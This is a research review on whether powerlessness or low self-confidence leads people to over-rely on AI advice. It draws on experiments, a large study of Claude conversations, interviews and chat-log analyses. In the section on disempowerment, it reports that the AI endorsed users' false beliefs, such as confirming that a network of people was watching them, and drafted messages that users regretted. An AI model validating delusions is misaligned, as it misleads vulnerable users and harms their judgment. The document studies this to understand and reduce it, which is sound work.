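These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiments on human advisors, in which people who felt powerful gave advice less weight, because people may be willing to use AI and still overrule it. Suppose that 60% of people who feel powerful ask a chatbot about a decision, and that 20% of those who ask follow it when it is wrong. Suppose also that 40% of people who feel powerless ask, and that 30% of those follow it when it is wrong. Wrong advice would then mislead 12% of each group. People who feel powerless would score lower in a study of willingness to use AI but would defer more in a study that gave everyone the same advice.

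### When the AI system takes control

In *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity*, Frank and Otterbring (2023) describe five experiments on AI shopping assistants. In the first, 710 people from representative samples in the United States and Britain imagined buying a digital camera. One assistant would tell them when the savings were greatest, and the other would buy the camera then with their money. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average likelihood of using the assistant was 4.85 for the one that told them when to buy and 3.70 for the one that bought the camera itself (d = 0.61). A second experiment with 392 Americans found a similar difference after adjusting for personality, experience with AI and interest in technology.

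The third experiment tested whether feelings of power helped explain the lower ratings for the assistant that bought the camera by itself. The 241 participants rated how likely they were to use, try and subscribe to the assistant, then answered eight questions about power, including whether they could get the AI to listen to them. They felt less powerful with the assistant that bought the camera by itself. Holding this feeling constant reduced the gap in ratings from 1.48 points to 0.92, or by 38%.

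That figure probably overstates the role of powerlessness. Participants answered the questions about power after saying whether they would use the assistant, and someone who has just turned down a product may be inclined to say it wouldn't listen. Some of the questions also concerned power over the AI itself, not over life in general.

The last two experiments introduced scarcity. When 417 Americans imagined that good vacuum cleaners would soon be hard to find, 21.1% chose the assistant that bought one without asking, compared with 15.6% when they were plentiful. In the final experiment, with 221 people, the autonomous assistant made people feel powerless in ordinary shopping, which made them less willing to use it. This indirect effect was close to zero in a Black Friday scenario where the best cameras were selling out.

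The woman looking for a flat faces this kind of scarcity. If every decent flat goes within an hour, it would be sensible to let an assistant apply without waiting for her. The need for speed would explain that choice just as well as deference caused by powerlessness. But even under scarcity, almost four in five participants kept the assistant that left the purchase to them.

All of this dates from 2023, when few people had used an assistant that could buy things unprompted, and Frank and Otterbring expected acceptance to grow with experience. In the 2026 experiment by Park and colleagues, participants were still much more likely to reject every AI advisor if it would act for them. *The impact of perceived control and power on adolescents' acceptance intention* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2022) examined a travel app's chatbot that gave advice but didn't act on it. The chatbot recommended either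 one package tour or three, and 128 young people completed the questions. How much control they felt over the choice affected how useful they found the chatbot, which in turn affected their willingness to use it again. Their general sense of power changed the strength of the link. Being able to adjust an algorithm's output even slightly also makes people less averse to it, according to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*.

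These participants all responded to imagined situations, but in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people actually replied to emails. They did so unaided, by writing prompts for an AI, or by answering the AI's questions. Answering questions gave them a weaker sense of agency and control than either of the other methods. Judging from the published statistics, only about 12 people took part, though the differences were very consistent among them. So an AI system can reduce people's sense of control while they are using it willingly. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether deferring to AI on personal questions makes people's decisions feel less like their own.

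People may dislike losing control to anyone, human or machine. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option promised a return of 3% or 21%, and each either invested the money automatically or left the final say to the participant. Participants gave their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm):

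| Feature | Average preference without it | Average preference with it | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm promises the higher return | 2.57 | 4.97 | 25.5% |
| Expert promises the higher return | 4.80 | 2.67 | 20.1% |
| Algorithm leaves the final say to the user | 3.49 | 3.99 | 1.4% |
| Expert leaves the final say to the user | 4.10 | 3.43 | 2.0% |

Overall, people had no significant preference for either. They wanted control from both and cared far more about money, so Schaap and Bosse conclude that control has only a modest influence.

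That conclusion depends on the size of the returns, because almost any effect would look modest beside a difference of 18 percentage points. If preference rises in proportion to the promised return, participants valued having the final say as much as another 4 to 6 percentage points of return, which is a lot when the stock market returns about 10% in an average year. Still, someone who urgently needs the money might give up the final say for a better return without regarding the algorithm as an authority.

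Schaap and Bosse also caution that people's choices in hypothetical scenarios can differ from what they do in practice. They cite Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), who found that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether or how they used those forecasts.

People often have no say over the AI systems that their government uses. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a preregistered survey experiment in the United Kingdom in which people read about tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions handled by either humans or AI. When the description stressed how efficient the AI was, people trusted the government more but felt less in control. Both trust and perceived control fell sharply when the description instead stressed that nobody could properly assess the AI's decisions, that the government could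 no longer manage without it, or that citizens had no way to challenge it.

The first result looks a little like compensatory control, since people felt less control and trusted an external agent more. But efficiency alone could explain the higher trust, and trust fell when perceived control fell further. That drop also fits poorly with system justification, which predicts that people will defend a system they depend on and cannot escape. Reading that there was no way back made people trust the government less. However, reading about a government's dependence on AI is quite different from needing next month's benefits from it. Wuttke and colleagues also measured how much control people felt they had as citizens over public decisions, not over their lives as a whole.

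### Unfair treatment by people

Powerlessness that comes from society might have the opposite effect if AI seems to offer a way to avoid the people responsible. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea in four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, during the COVID-19 pandemic and before chatbots were widely used. In the first study, 1,060 Americans imagined being short of breath and choosing between two hospitals that were running out of equipment. A doctor decided which patients came first at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other.

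Before choosing, half of the participants read that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths. The text added that, according to some evidence, white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients. Average preferences, from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm), were as follows:

| Participants | Without the text on inequality | With it |
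|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White | 2.06 | 2.40 |

The effect was large for Black participants (d = 0.81) and fairly small for White ones (d = 0.30). But Black participants still only reached the middle of the scale, meaning they had no clear preference for either hospital.

The text could have made Black participants feel powerless by telling them that people like them were dying at a much higher rate, but it also gave them a good reason to avoid the doctor. Bigman and colleagues did not set out to change perceived control. They propose that such information weakens doctors' authority, so people defer to them less. A version of the text that blamed the deaths on crowded housing would help to separate the two explanations. If powerlessness were responsible, people who read that version should still move toward the algorithm, even though the doctors had done nothing wrong.

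Wu (2025) studied a belief closer to perceived control in *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*. Across seven experiments with 961 people, attributing inequality to external causes increased people's preference for decisions made by algorithms, in settings including healthcare and recruitment. Believing that outside forces determine who gets rich is similar to believing that they determine one's own life, but not the same. The outside forces people have in mind may also include prejudiced employers, in which case they might prefer an algorithm because it would replace those employers.

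Comparing AI with humans can shift people's opinions without any loss of control. *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, from the University of Exeter, describes a survey experiment in which more than 11,000 people in eight European countries judged how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. The researchers varied only the order of the questions, so that some people considered human recruiters first and others considered AI first. People who started with the humans were less worried about the AI, while people who started with the AI were more worried about the humans. So if a tenant who has had ten rejections from landlords says she would rather have an algorithm choose, she may simply be comparing it with the landlords.

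### Thoughts of God

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight experiments. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, these covered choices of films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, and people who had been thinking about God were more willing to take an AI's recommendation over a person's. This is the reverse of what we would expect if God and AI were both sources of order, because thinking about one should then reduce the need for the other. Data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisers (automated investment services) were consistent with the experiments. One suggested reason is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which is close to feeling powerless, so the finding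 could have been indirect support for the idea that powerlessness makes people defer to AI.

The finding that thinking about God increases acceptance of AI did not replicate. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. Its entry in FORRT's replication atlas, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, records a failed replication and gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. Even the largest would mean thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's reliance on AI.

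Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they say they cannot identify why the effects failed to appear. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest that participants may have differed in how well they followed the instructions, and that the effect may depend on what people already think of AI. Opinions of AI may well have changed between the two sets of experiments, but if the effect disappears when opinions change, it is of little use for predicting how people treat chatbots now. The data from 21 countries cannot replace the experimental evidence, because religious and non-religious people differ in many ways besides how often they think about God.

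The 2023 paper *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes an experiment that reversed the question and fits substitution better. In it, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI expressed less religious conviction afterward. The researchers wondered whether people see AI, like God, as less bound by the laws of nature than chemistry or medicine. Compensatory control theory would predict roughly this result if AI can take over some of God's role in keeping order. However, the experiment didn't lower anyone's perceived control, and a small drop in religious conviction doesn't show that people would take more advice from AI.

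### Confidence and unchecked advice

The experiments that come closest to showing over-reliance are about self-confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 US adults write plans for four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The participant with the most complete plan for each event would earn a $10 bonus. Participants first rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI, and could then press a button to see a plan written by GPT-4. Everyone who pressed the button for a given event saw essentially the same plan, from which the researchers had removed an important step.

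Participants asked for the AI's plan more often when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. Those who used it wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's was long, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed key information. The experiment measured real behavior with money at stake, and participants could have found the flaw. But the flaw was an omission, which is harder to spot than a wrong number. A chatbot that helps the woman plan her application for housing aid could leave out a deadline without anything in its answer looking wrong.

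A second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Receiving advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. Someone who consults a chatbot because she doubts herself might therefore end up feeling more capable, even if her plan still lacks a step. Researchers who measured her confidence only afterward could conclude that confident people rely on AI more, even though she asked because her confidence was low.

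Colombatto and colleagues measured people's initial confidence but did not change it, so something else may have led people to ask for advice. Doubting one's ability to plan a camping trip is also much narrower than feeling powerless. Still, these results suggest that if a threat to people's sense of control made them doubt their ability at a task, they would ask for more advice. The results also suggest that asking for advice does not make people careful.

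Research on robo-advisers is less consistent, and Frank and Otterbring list two studies that point in opposite directions. In a study of 404 participants, Flavián and colleagues (2022) found that people who were uncomfortable with technology, because it seemed too complex or beyond their control, were more inclined to use a robo-adviser. This is one of the few results that link a feeling of lacking control to greater openness to an automated adviser, but the feeling was about technology, and the study measured only people's intention to use a robo-adviser. Piehlmaier (2022) studied 2,000 investors and found that overconfident ones were more likely to adopt robo-advice. Perhaps people who overrate their knowledge of investing also believe they can tell a good robo-adviser from a bad one.

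### Capability and personalization

Researchers can explain much of the variation in people's preferences between AI and humans without mentioning power or control. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. The researchers concluded that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to require attention to the individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human. For example, people readily use AI for stock forecasts, but many would rather see a human doctor about skin cancer, even if the AI is more accurate, because they want someone to consider their particular circumstances.

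This suggests another explanation for Ren and Hu's results. Power made a difference for medicine and dating, where people want individual attention, but not for finance, where they want it less. People who feel powerless may therefore resist AI because they especially want someone to recognize them as individuals. The woman who lost her flat could easily feel that way after weeks of form letters. She also sees her situation as unlike anyone else's, which by itself should make her prefer a human adviser.

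However, the meta-analysis compares AI with other people, not with the user's own judgment. A person might prefer a human adviser to a chatbot and still trust the chatbot more than herself. Self-doubt could even cause both preferences, since someone who doubts her own judgment wants the best adviser she can find.

Studies that measured attitudes also found more favorable results for AI than studies that measured behavior. Nearly all the experiments on power and control measured attitudes or intentions, so they may overstate how readily people would use AI in practice. This would distort a comparison between people who feel powerful and people who feel powerless only if the gap between attitudes and behavior is wider in one group, which it could be. For example, a person who says she dislikes AI may still use it every day because she can't afford a lawyer, while someone with savings can hire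 one.

The meta-analysis also found that people were more favorable to AI in countries with low unemployment. Perceived control falls during unemployment, so if losing control over their lives drove people toward AI, one might expect the opposite. But high unemployment also gives people a reason to resent a technology that might take their jobs, and a national average is weak evidence of whether unemployed people in a country view AI differently from employed people.

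## Surveys, interviews and chat logs of AI users

Most of the experiments on AI advice asked people to imagine using a system. Chat logs and interviews show what people actually ask chatbots to do, including people going through events that experimenters can't create, such as a divorce or an eviction. However, few studies of these logs and interviews measured perceived control, and people who feel powerless also differ from other users in many other respects.

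### Vulnerability and authority in Claude conversations

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations in their place. A small model first screened out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales.

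Three scales measure what the researchers call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. The other four measure things that might raise this risk. Vulnerability covers distressing circumstances, such as a bereavement or social isolation. Authority projection means placing the AI's judgment above one's own. Reliance and dependency concerns whether the user can cope when the AI is unavailable, and attachment concerns emotional bonds with it. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed both Sharma and McCain, gives these approximate rates:

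| Scale | Moderate | Severe | A severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 | The user is in acute crisis or completely isolated |
| Attachment | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 | The user's sense of self depends on the AI |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 | The user cannot get through the day without the AI |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 | The user submits to the AI as a master, parent or god |
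| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The AI confirms a delusion |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user leaves questions of right and wrong to the AI |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

These are shares of conversations, not of people, and somebody in crisis may start many conversations in a week.

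The researchers examined 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability but only 539 with moderate or severe authority projection, in which users openly submit to the AI. Even if all 539 of those users were vulnerable, they would make up less than 2% of the vulnerable group, so open submission is a rare response to hardship.

Unstated deference could be much more common than stated deference, because the authority scale counts only explicit statements such as "you know better than me." A user who follows every suggestion without comment scores "none," and so does one who asks for help with 20 decisions but never calls the AI's judgment superior. The action scale comes closer to measuring behavior, and 13,172 conversations scored moderate or severe on it, about 24 times as many as on the authority scale.

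The authority scale also misclassified some conversations. In the second most common kind among the 539, users placed themselves above the AI, for example by making it call them "Master," which is the opposite of authority projection. In the most common kind, users treated the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser. A smaller group treated it as a spiritual or divine authority, and some of these users asked its permission to go to sleep. This group comes closest to treating AI as the kind of external agent that compensatory control theory describes. The AI's apparent knowledge explains the expert role just as easily as the theory does.

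### Why vulnerability and disempowerment rose together

The more severe any of the four factors was, the more often conversations showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The increase was steadiest for vulnerability and dependency. But the scales themselves could have produced much of this link, so even if vulnerable people feel powerless, it may be weaker evidence than it looks that powerlessness makes people defer.

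The instructions to Claude define vulnerability as a reduced capacity for autonomy that makes a person more susceptible to harm or disempowerment through AI, so part of the outcome is already in the definition of the cause. Vulnerability also differs from low perceived control. One example of severe vulnerability is a user with an eating disorder who feels "finally in control of something." But the instructions lower the rating for people who are coping actively, so the ratings may partly reflect perceived control. Nobody knows how much.

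The same model also rated the factors and the outcomes from the same text. Under its instructions for the outcome scales, high stakes such as mental health crises, legal jeopardy and major financial decisions increase severity. Those circumstances also make a user vulnerable. If two people asked the same number of questions and accepted the same number of answers, the one in crisis would still score higher on both vulnerability and severity. Similarly, a user's statement that they trust the AI's judgment more than their own counts toward both a factor, authority projection, and an outcome, value judgment distortion.

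Differences in conversation length could also create a link between mentioning a crisis and handing over decisions, even if neither affects the other. Suppose that in every exchange there is a 1% chance that the user mentions a crisis and, independently, a 1% chance that the user hands over a decision. Each has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a conversation of 10 exchanges, and about a 63% chance in a conversation of 100. If half of all conversations have 10 exchanges and half have 100, users will hand over a decision in 56% of the conversations that mention a crisis and 25% of the others. Claude was instructed to consider how often something happened relative to the length of the conversation, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

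Disempowerment potential also varied by topic. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% of those about software. Vulnerable people presumably talk more about their relationships than about software, so they would score higher even if they deferred no more than anyone else discussing a relationship.

To check Claude's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. This is fairly reassuring about each scale separately, but it doesn't make the link between them more convincing, because a person who reads a whole conversation can also let an impression of the user's troubles affect the other ratings.

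Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation of looking at each conversation in isolation. They could not tell whether the same person deferred more after losing a job than before. That comparison would be far more informative than comparing people in crisis with people asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Bad advice, regret and approval

A conversation can score high for disempowerment potential even if the user did not follow bad advice. In conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, the AI most often endorsed something the user already thought. For instance, some users suspected that a network of people was watching them, and Claude told them they were right. These users became more convinced of a false belief without replacing their own judgment with the AI's, and if anything, the AI deferred to them.

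Action distortion is closer to deference, since in its most common forms the AI wrote complete scripts for the user's messages or made decisions for the user. But the scale counts repeated delegation regardless of the quality of the advice. If the woman who lost her flat asked a chatbot whether to pay the deposit, what to write to the landlord and whether to follow up, her conversation could count as moderate even with excellent answers.

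Over-reliance is clearest in the cases where users expressed regret. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Typically, the user had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. One user who had put the AI's opinion ahead of their own wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. But regret doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because sensible messages sometimes get angry replies.

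Signs of actual distortion became more common as each of the four factors grew more severe, and authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations. People who openly rank the AI above themselves may be more likely to act on its advice and regret it. But they may just talk more about their feelings toward the AI, including their regrets.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three outcome scales, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but users who had come to believe something false continued to approve.

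The researchers suggest the high approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer." It could also mean people like being agreed with, or that the advice helped. The results combine all users, so they don't show whether people in difficult circumstances enjoyed handing over decisions more than others did. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and may be more likely to rate those that went unusually well or badly.

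The dependence explanation holds that people come to overrate an adviser they cannot replace, so it predicts that users without other support will rely on AI most. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependency, users had no working human support. Most had some support, but with gaps. Some dismissed the alternatives they had, such as a user who complained that six years of therapy had fixed nothing. Without knowing how many other Claude users lack support, we can't tell whether a quarter is high.

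### Daily users with unstable lives

In a Google-funded interview study of 51 daily AI users, Beacock and colleagues identified two characteristics that seemed to affect how people used chatbots. One was how stable their lives were, which depended on things such as money, housing and support from friends and family. The other was what the researchers call internal conviction, meaning confidence in one's own judgment and clarity about one's values and future.

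Angela, an American who worked several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She described her chatbot as her personal trainer, nutritionist, adviser and "big sister," and consulted it about men, grief, her diet and problems at work. She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with a close network of friends, used AI mostly for administration, lesson planning and proofreading. He saw it strictly as a tool and didn't understand why anyone would want an emotional connection with it.

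The people who deferred most had low internal conviction. Lila, another American, kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails and then blamed herself for wasting time. She had come to believe that anything it wrote was much better than what she could write, and said she had always thought of herself that way. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to another chatbot as soon as ChatGPT got stuck.

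Participants with unstable lives seemed to use AI for more things and expect more from it, while those who lacked self-confidence tended to rank its judgment above their own. Instability and self-doubt could still be connected, since losing a job and a flat may make a person doubt herself. The paper doesn't report how many participants had both, and with only 51 people in total, that count would be weak evidence.

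Angela's account fits the idea of AI as a tool for regaining control at least as well as the idea of AI as an external agent. A person who has found an external agent should feel that things are being taken care of, but Angela felt that she could do more herself. She was the one who left her partner and challenged her manager, even if the chatbot suggested how. People with unstable lives also have more problems to solve, which could by itself explain why they use a general-purpose tool more widely.

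Many participants also felt more capable personally but no more able to influence government, the labor market or technology. Elsa, a German actor and writer, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. People who used chatbots every day might have had fewer such worries if the chatbots had convinced them that the world was in good order.

But the external-agent explanation has some support. Angela's chatbot had taken her best friend's place, and she called it her big sister, which suggests she saw it as more than a tool. In theory, a restored sense of order also helps people pursue their goals, so an external agent could eventually make someone feel more capable too. Nathan was confident that Singapore's government would regulate AI for the benefit of society. He may have needed less from a chatbot because he already had a government he trusted, as the theory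 would predict. A simpler explanation is that he had a steady job and plenty of friends.

The researchers were studying agency and asked participants to reflect on how AI had affected their lives over time. That question may have prompted participants to describe what they had achieved. Asking whom they trusted to make sense of a confusing world might have drawn more answers about external agents. The study also had no comparison group of people with unstable lives who had stopped using chatbots or had never tried one.

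People who feel more capable and in control because a chatbot helps them make decisions can still make worse decisions than they would have made without it. Dagmar, a German lawyer, used chatbots for translation in her practice even though she found their wrong answers so believable that she struggled to recognize them. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains participants described may be illusory.

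### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues measured how often people ask chatbots to settle personal questions. Besides "decision-maker," they define three roles in which users treat a chatbot as an oracle. An "interpreter" says what a situation means, an "evaluator" says whether something is right or reasonable, and a "ghost-writer" decides what the user should say. Each role has a counterpart that leaves the judgment to the user. For example, asking whether a text message means a friend is upset makes the chatbot an interpreter, while asking for several ways to read the message does not.

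Researchers used an AI model to sort about 69,000 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In both collections, when people asked about the meaning of a situation or about right and wrong, they wanted a verdict more than 90% of the time. When choosing what to do, they asked the chatbot to decide about 45% of the time and otherwise asked for options.

One would expect this if people wanted explanations more than instructions, as they might if AI restored their sense of order by making events understandable. But it may also reflect how people ordinarily phrase questions. People who wonder what a message means usually ask what it means, even when they are talking to a friend whose opinion they intend to ignore. Asking for a verdict is also not yet deference, because the user can reject the answer.

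To see how individuals' habits changed, the researchers recruited 52 people who donated chat histories containing 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of requests that treated the chatbot as an oracle rose steadily (r = 0.80 across three-month periods), and requests for interpretation rose especially steadily (r = 0.92). These correlations don't measure how large the increases were. Chatbots improved a great deal over those years and people grew used to them, so the rise doesn't imply that users felt more powerless.

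In a separate experiment, 520 Americans discussed a decision they were unsure about with an AI. Some knew it was an AI, while the others believed it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages to the known AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human, a gap that came mainly from requests to make the decision. People may see AI as more authoritative than a stranger, but they may also find it rude to ask a stranger to make their decisions. The AI may also have written differently when playing a human, which could have changed how people responded.

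Within the AI group, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to make an oracle request, with 55% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in warmth. Kay and colleagues found in 2008 that low control made people defend only governments they trusted, so warmth might matter here for the same reason. The AI experiment can't show this, because it did not lower anyone's perceived control.

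The chatbot's behavior also affects how people use it. Cheng and colleagues reanalyzed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked regularly to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the researchers had assigned people to chatbots at random, the users' circumstances are unlikely to explain the difference. Reactance would lead people to resist an AI that keeps contradicting them, so it is surprising that they apparently asked the challenging chatbot for more judgments about what was right than the balanced one.

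Cheng and colleagues report no measure of perceived control. Apart from the participant mentioned earlier who handed over decisions when stressed, the best hint is from a donor who explained a high rate of oracle requests by saying "I doubt myself a LOT," and worried about doing or saying the wrong thing. The donor was describing low confidence, which doesn't necessarily come from a lack of control.

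Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked their uses of AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common one. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide fourth, when it was first, and asking it to lay out different perspectives second, when it was second to last. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. Surveys that ask people how much they depend on AI are therefore likely to miss a good deal of that dependence, and the errors may not be random. Someone who likes to feel in control might be especially reluctant to notice how many decisions a chatbot makes for them.

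### Self-efficacy and dependence on AI

Most of the relevant surveys measure students' self-efficacy, the belief that one can perform tasks or influence outcomes. General self-efficacy is close to perceived control, but many of these surveys cover only academic work.

*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites studies in which people with lower self-efficacy relied more on generative AI for decisions, emotional support and academic problems. *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students* proposes that students who doubt their abilities see a task as too difficult, and AI offers immediate help that makes it seem manageable. With enough repetition, using AI this way could become a habit. This explanation involves low confidence and the use of AI as a tool, not a need for order or a belief in the AI's authority.

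Other studies have found the opposite. *Does generative AI dependence foster creativity?* cites research in which people who used AI more, or depended on it more, had higher self-efficacy. *Techno-emotional projection* mentions a study in which students with better academic results relied on AI more. Ambitious students may have more work to do or be quicker to adopt a useful technology.

Some of the disagreement could come from how the studies define their measures. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* defines dependency as including reduced confidence when AI is unavailable and difficulty completing academic tasks without it. A student with little confidence in her own work is likely to report both, even if she uses AI no more than her classmates, so this measure will tend to go with low self-efficacy. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*,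 self-efficacy means confidence in using AI tools effectively. People with that confidence might well use AI more, regardless of how much control they feel over their lives.

Questionnaires about dependence also measure something different from over-reliance. Typical statements are "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots." A person could agree with both and still check every answer a chatbot gives. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared such measures with young adults' accounts of their behavior and found that the two did not always match, particularly when the measures were based on time spent with chatbots. For example, someone who uses a chatbot for six hours a day to write code may defer to it less than someone who asks it once a month for advice about a possible divorce.

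### Whether AI use changes perceived control

A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether feeling powerless or relying on AI came first. The 67-nation survey on low control and support for government responsibility has the same kind of limitation. According to social cognitive theory, people gain self-efficacy mainly by mastering difficult things. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates* raises the possibility that students who persistently rely on AI skip the struggle that mastery requires, and so gradually lose faith in their abilities. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* cites studies in education and at work that link heavy dependence with declining self-confidence and weaker independent problem-solving.

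But AI use could also raise perceived control. Many of the daily users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed believed it had raised theirs. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, AI advice increased people's confidence in themselves. *Does generative AI dependence foster creativity?* suggests that this is because succeeding with help can also feel like mastery. One effect may also follow the other. Someone may feel capable for months while using a chatbot, then feel less in control when she has to manage without it.

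The direction of this reverse effect makes a large difference to what a survey would find. Suppose that feeling less in control really does increase reliance on AI:

reliance = −0.3 × perceived control + other influences

perceived control = b × reliance + other influences

Here b is the effect of reliance on perceived control. If the other influences on each are unrelated and vary equally, the survey would find these correlations:

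| Effect of relying on AI | b | Correlation between perceived control and reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers perceived control | −0.3 | −0.55 |
| Does not change it | 0 | −0.29 |
| Raises perceived control | 0.3 | 0 |

Powerlessness has the same effect on reliance in all three rows. In the first row, the survey would make the effect look almost twice as strong as it is. In the last row, it would show no link, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that powerlessness doesn't matter. This could easily happen with chatbots if people who feel powerless turn to them and then feel better.

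*Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered four questions about their locus of control before and after a writing task, which some did with AI and some without. The experiment measured reliance as the share of characters that the AI had written. Because it measured the same people twice, it can detect a change in perceived control after they use AI, but one writing task is poor evidence about the effects of asking a chatbot what to do for a year. The share of text is also an imperfect measure of deference, because a person can decide exactly what a letter should say and then let an AI write every word.

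## How to measure the effect in people and in AI systems

An experiment could test whether feeling powerless makes people rely more on AI advice by lowering some participants' sense of control before anyone sees the advice. A single survey can't show whether one causes the other. The numbers in the experiment proposed below are hypothetical unless they come from a named study.

### Taking control away

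Recalling a lucky event did not make people feel less in control of their lives, so the experiment should give them a real but brief experience of having no control. Participants could play a game in which they file 20 claims for small payments with a simulated benefits office. In the high-control group, a claim succeeds when the participant attaches the right documents, and participants can work out which ones those are. In the low-control group, the documents make no difference. Instead, the office approves and rejects each person's claims in the same order as those of a matched participant in the high-control group. The two earn the same amount and differ only in whether their own choices affected the result.

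People may not notice that they lack control. A low-control participant whose claims start to succeed may conclude that she has discovered the rule, as some participants in the 2008 experiment believed they had controlled a green circle that nobody controlled. A closing notice saying that the office never read her documents would correct this belief but might also make her angry, so the researchers would have to measure mood in every group.

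A neutral group copies out the same forms for a fixed payment, with nothing to win or lose. Comparing the other two groups with this one would show which of them behaves unusually.

Losing control in a game may not change how much control people feel over their lives. It may also make them think they are bad at tests, which is low confidence in a task rather than a feeling of powerlessness. The researchers should therefore ask separately about people's current sense of control over their lives, their control over the claims in the game, and their confidence in each answer to the questions that follow. Those questions should cover an unrelated subject, such as school science, so that failing at paperwork doesn't give people a reason to doubt their answers. An extra group could have control in the game and then fail an impossible set of practice science questions. If this group took as much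 advice as the low-control group, self-doubt would be enough to explain the result.

The questions about control should come before the advice, because help from an AI can change how much control people feel, as *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* found. But the questions may prompt people to insist that they are in control, which is why Stojanov and colleagues dropped them from one of their experiments. A compromise is to question a random half of the participants straight after the game and the rest at the end, then compare how the two halves used the advice. The researchers should also decide beforehand how far perceived control over life must fall, because if it hardly falls, the experiment can't test the theory, whatever people do with the advice.

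Researchers need a separate question, asked after the AI gives its advice, to measure how much control people feel over a decision made with it. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they felt in control of the decision-making process when using a decision aid. Someone could give a low rating because the interface left her few choices and still feel in charge of her life.

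### Offering right and wrong advice

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to plant wrong answers in the advice participants see. Leading AI models now rarely get easy questions wrong, so a live model would give participants almost no wrong advice to follow. Harder questions would produce more errors, but participants would struggle to recognize them.

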